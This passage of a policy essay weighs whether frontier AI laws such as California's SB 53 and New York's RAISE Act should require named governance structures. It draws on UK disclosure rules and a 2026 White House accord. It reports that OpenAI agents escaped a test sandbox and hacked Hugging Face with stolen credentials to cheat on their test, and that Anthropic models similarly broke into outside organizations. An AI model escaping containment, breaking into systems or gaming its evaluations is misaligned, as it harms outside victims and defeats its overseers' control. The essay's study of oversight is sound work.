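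The common benchmark still allowed the laws to differ. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports, created a new office, required large developers to register, and set a higher penalty for repeated violations. Keeping the requirement that one senior person be responsible for compliance would have been a smaller departure from California's text than any of these.

The RAISE Act's sponsors had enough influence in December 2025 to win several additions to Hochul's first proposal, which was nearly identical to SB 53. The senior-personnel clause was not among them, so the sponsors either did not ask for it or gave it up for something they valued more. Most of the additions concern what companies tell the public and the state, which suggests that the sponsors cared more about outside scrutiny than about how companies assign responsibility internally.

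### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Both states also wrote their laws while the federal government was threatening to override them. When the California expert report appeared in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (GovTech, *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*). Congress passed its budget bill that summer without the moratorium. The July draft of SB 53 stated that the act would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted (overrode) it.

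New York faced more immediate pressure. President Trump signed his executive order against burdensome state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The White House's later National Policy Framework for AI called for preempting state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

This gave New York a sensible reason to adopt California's text. Critics of state regulation complain that companies could face fifty different sets of rules, and that complaint is weaker when two large states have nearly the same law. A law that mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans is also easier to defend as "minimally burdensome" than one that bans certain releases.

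There is less reason to think federal pressure caused the loss of the senior-personnel clause. Designating somebody would add little work for a company that must already write, publish and follow a safety framework. The executive order also came too late to affect California, where Newsom had signed SB 53 in September. The moratorium debate could have encouraged California's drafters to write a lighter bill, but neither Wiener, in his statement to the committee, nor the committee, in its summary of the bill, gave it as a reason.

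Lighter laws may still draw federal attention, even if the states hoped to avoid it. Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws possible prime targets for a federal challenge, even after New York's amendments. New York still opened its registration portal in November 2026. A successful challenge to either law could remove the duty to publish a framework, including the description of internal governance.

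## Whether making firms describe their governance improves it

Nobody seems to have argued publicly that SB 53 should leave out the senior-personnel clause, but there is a reasonable argument for leaving such clauses out of a law. It has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which internal structure works best at a frontier AI company.
2. The companies differ, so a structure that suits one may not suit another.
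3. If every company publishes its arrangements, outsiders can compare them.
4. Comparison pushes the weaker companies to improve.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes nearly all of this case, describing SB 53 as a way to start with "structured transparency" and gather the evidence that later rules will need. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar argument in the California expert report, but they also wanted outside checks. The founders of Trustible, an AI governance vendor, write in Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about companies showing publicly that they have thought hard about it.

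### Replies to the case for disclosure

A legislature can set a minimum for governance even though nobody knows the best structure. To require that somebody be responsible for a safety plan, it only has to believe that having nobody in charge is worse. A defender of disclosure could answer that minimums tend to lock in early guesses, because once a law names a post, companies fill it and stop looking for anything better. That is a good objection to a law that prescribes details such as a committee's size and meeting schedule, but a weak one to SB 1047's clause, which left the responsible person's rank, powers and reporting line almost entirely to the company.

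A law can set a default governance structure and let companies depart from it if they give reasons. This leaves room for differences between companies: a formal committee may add little where two founders personally approve every release, but a division of a large conglomerate may need one. Britain has regulated listed companies this way for decades.

Because companies have published descriptions of their governance, readers can make some comparisons, for instance between OpenAI's release process and Google's. But readers are comparing documents, and the company with the less detailed document could have better governance.

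The premise that comparison raises standards is the most doubtful. Brookings predicts that large customers, investors and acquirers will routinely expect companies to have governance procedures. A bank choosing between two models may well prefer the supplier with a proper risk committee. However, the disasters these laws address would mostly hurt people who are neither customers nor investors, so the bank has little reason to pay more for protection against an engineered pathogen. It may have a stronger reason to buy from whichever company releases the better model first.

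The leading companies may also have had little to change. Brookings reports that Anthropic noted SB 53 largely matched what it was already doing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the law provides "real accountability", according to Jacobs in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. Making an existing promise binding is useful, but it does not improve the company's governance.

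### The case for required structures

The opposing argument is that a company can publish a nearly empty description, that outsiders cannot check whether it is true, and that a role fixed by law gives someone inside the company the standing to object.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* contains a version of the first two. It concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The analysis rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, with three rated "partial", five "vague" and two "absent". The "vague" rating for governance concerns the lack of a dedicated state regulator, not the clause about companies' internal practices. The "vague" rating for accountability is more relevant here, since it rests partly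 on the lack of an independent audit.

Brookings also worries about empty descriptions, and lists as an open question whether companies' transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate". Reviewers gave published frameworks low grades, which suggests that many were vague before the law took effect. A supporter of disclosure can reply that vagueness can be fixed. New York already requires detail, and its new office could define what counts as detailed without telling companies how to organize themselves.

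The premise about verification is correct, but it supports required structures less than their supporters might hope. If a law requires a company to appoint a senior compliance officer, an outsider can confirm that she was appointed, but not that anyone listens to her. So the premise is really an argument for audits and inspections, which would help under either kind of law.

RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a voluntary approach from Anthropic that uses "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work within an AI company with access similar to an employee's, including to its decisions about training and deployment. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An embedded evaluator could notice that a safety committee had stopped meeting. But there are no settled standards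 yet for what evaluators may see, what they may publish or who should pay them. Anthropic suggests that the money may eventually have to come from an industry pool or from government.

One argument for legally requiring companies to designate someone responsible for compliance is that it gives that person standing to object, which disclosure cannot easily do. An engineer who emails the chief executive to say that a release should wait is offering an opinion outside her job, and he can thank her and move on. If she is the designated person, ignoring the same email looks much worse in a later lawsuit, and both of them know this when she writes it. SB 1047's audit clause, with its check on "empowerment", seems to rest on this idea.

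There are two reasonable objections to giving one person the formal job of raising concerns. The chief executive, who chooses that person and can replace them, may pick someone who won't object. Other employees may also speak up less because they see objecting as that person's job. I think both objections show that the role needs protection, such as limits on dismissal or a right to address the board, but neither shows that a company is better off without it.

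### Evidence from two British disclosure rules

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is close to a pure disclosure rule. A business with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. The law suggests topics, such as policies, training and checks on suppliers, but doesn't require any of them. A company may even state that it has taken no steps.

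Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss led an independent review of the act for the British government, which reported in 2019. The reviewers estimated that around 40% of eligible companies were not complying with the reporting duty, and complained that a number of others treated the statement as a tick-box exercise. The estimate did not come from a controlled sample, and it does not directly show whether there was less slavery.

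That figure mostly doesn't carry over to frontier AI. Section 54 has no fines and covers thousands of companies, most of which get little press attention. SB 53 has penalties and covers a handful of famous companies, so failure to publish should be rare. The tick-box problem carries over better, because it comes from letting a company choose how much to say. After a few years of disclosure without a required structure, the reviewers recommended, among other changes, that each company have a named board member personally accountable for the statement.

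The UK's corporate governance code for listed companies, by contrast, recommends structures, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, and a company must either comply with each provision or explain why it hasn't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and recorded whether each complied with the code's main provisions and, if not, what explanation it gave.

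Compliance rose over the period, as supporters of disclosure would predict. But companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders a standard explanation containing little information. A 2009 study for the European Commission found the same problem in other countries, where companies departing from their national codes failed to explain themselves adequately in more than 60% of cases.

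It is also unclear whether disclosure caused the rise in compliance. The study had no comparison group of similar companies not subject to the code, and the Enron scandal and a major revision of the code happened in the same years. Either might have made boards more careful.

In related work on the same companies, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that those which departed from the code for well-explained reasons performed particularly well. This supports the premise that companies differ and that a uniform rule would do some harm. (Though perhaps well-run companies simply write better explanations. And the measure was business performance, which is not much like avoiding a catastrophe.)

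Unlike SB 53, the British code gave companies a template. It recommended that different people hold the top two jobs, so a shareholder could easily see when one person held both. Under SB 53, a reader who finds no mention of a senior compliance officer can't tell whether the company decided against having one or just didn't mention it. The pressure on British companies also came from shareholders, who can vote against directors, while the people most exposed to a frontier model's worst failures mostly have no vote. The rise in compliance with the British code is therefore better evidence for naming a default structure than for letting companies describe whatever they like.

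### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about two months after the company had published its Frontier Governance Framework.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The models had reduced guardrails because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment. They got onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face's servers and look for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

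One could read this as an engineering failure, since a committee reviewing the test might well have approved it if everyone believed that the environment was sealed. California's Attorney General blames governance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight".

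The governance explanation seems at least partly right, even by OpenAI's own account. Once a company weakens a model's safeguards, it depends on containment and monitoring. The unknown vulnerability explains how the agents got into Hugging Face, but not why the attack could continue for about two and a half days. The monitoring tools could have been poor, or nobody may have been responsible for acting on them. The public evidence doesn't settle which.

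Disclosure mostly did not help to reveal the failure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Senator Wiener now calls that omission a mistake. The attack was presumably not covered because the law's reportable incidents centre on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers, and a break-in at another company can happen without any of these.

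The published framework became useful in September, when the Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, compared it with OpenAI's recent releases. The group claimed that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the framework provides for rating each new model from one to three in each of four risk categories, and the Midas Project says it could not find those ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

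OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project responds that this framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July attack had just highlighted.

This is roughly how disclosure is supposed to work. An outside group with no special access read a promise, looked for the result and didn't find it. But the group complained two months after the attack, and it could check only whether certain ratings appeared in a document, not who had been watching the agents in July.

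Some evidence suggests that a named senior person would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic has described a role like that in detail, but its models had a similar problem. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that they escaped their test environments and broke into three outside organizations. The role therefore doesn't eliminate the risk, and two companies are far too few to tell whether it lowers it.

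OpenAI's response to the attack gives some reason to doubt that disclosure alone is enough. In August, according to Engadget, it called for California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would prescribe a practice, and it would bind OpenAI itself. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws went further and asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They said that such a pact would not replace government action.

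### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary and one page long, but it is much more specific about companies' internal structures than either state law.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The dates in the table come from a White House statement after a December 3 meeting with the companies, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

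| Structure | What each company promised | Date agreed in December | Do SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | No specific controls; the company describes its own |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 | No |
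| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | No |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 | No |

Six frontier AI companies agreed on four governance structures in a single page, so it is now hard to maintain that nobody could specify one. Critics can still argue that nobody knows the *best* structure, because the signers didn't claim to have found it and their agreement is not evidence that the structures work. But this is now a weaker argument against requiring a particular structure. A legislature in 2026 that wanted to require a board committee could point out that the companies had already accepted one.

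A defender of the state laws could call this hindsight, since SB 53 passed a year before the accord and everyone learned something about monitoring from the incidents of summer 2026. That defense is fair for controls against hacking but less convincing for audits and board committees, which are ordinary features of financial regulation. SB 1047 had also included a yearly audit in 2024.

The accord also shows how easily a named structure can lack substance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who counts as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications for auditors, but the accord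 does leave these points undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The accord doesn't mention a named senior officer either, and none of its four structures comes with an express power to stop a release.

The objection to empty descriptions also applies to required structures. "An independent committee" can mean as little as "our leadership team" unless somebody defines independence. California has started to address part of this problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the state enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

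The signers plan to fill the gaps by meeting regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and says that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Having a legislature write the standards would avoid much of the antitrust problem. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the same principles.

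Until then, the state laws can give the accord some force it lacks by itself if a company writes its new auditor and board committee into its frontier AI framework. From January 2027, New York's requirement of detail gives the company a reason to include them, because a framework that left out the main people checking the controls would describe the company's governance poorly.
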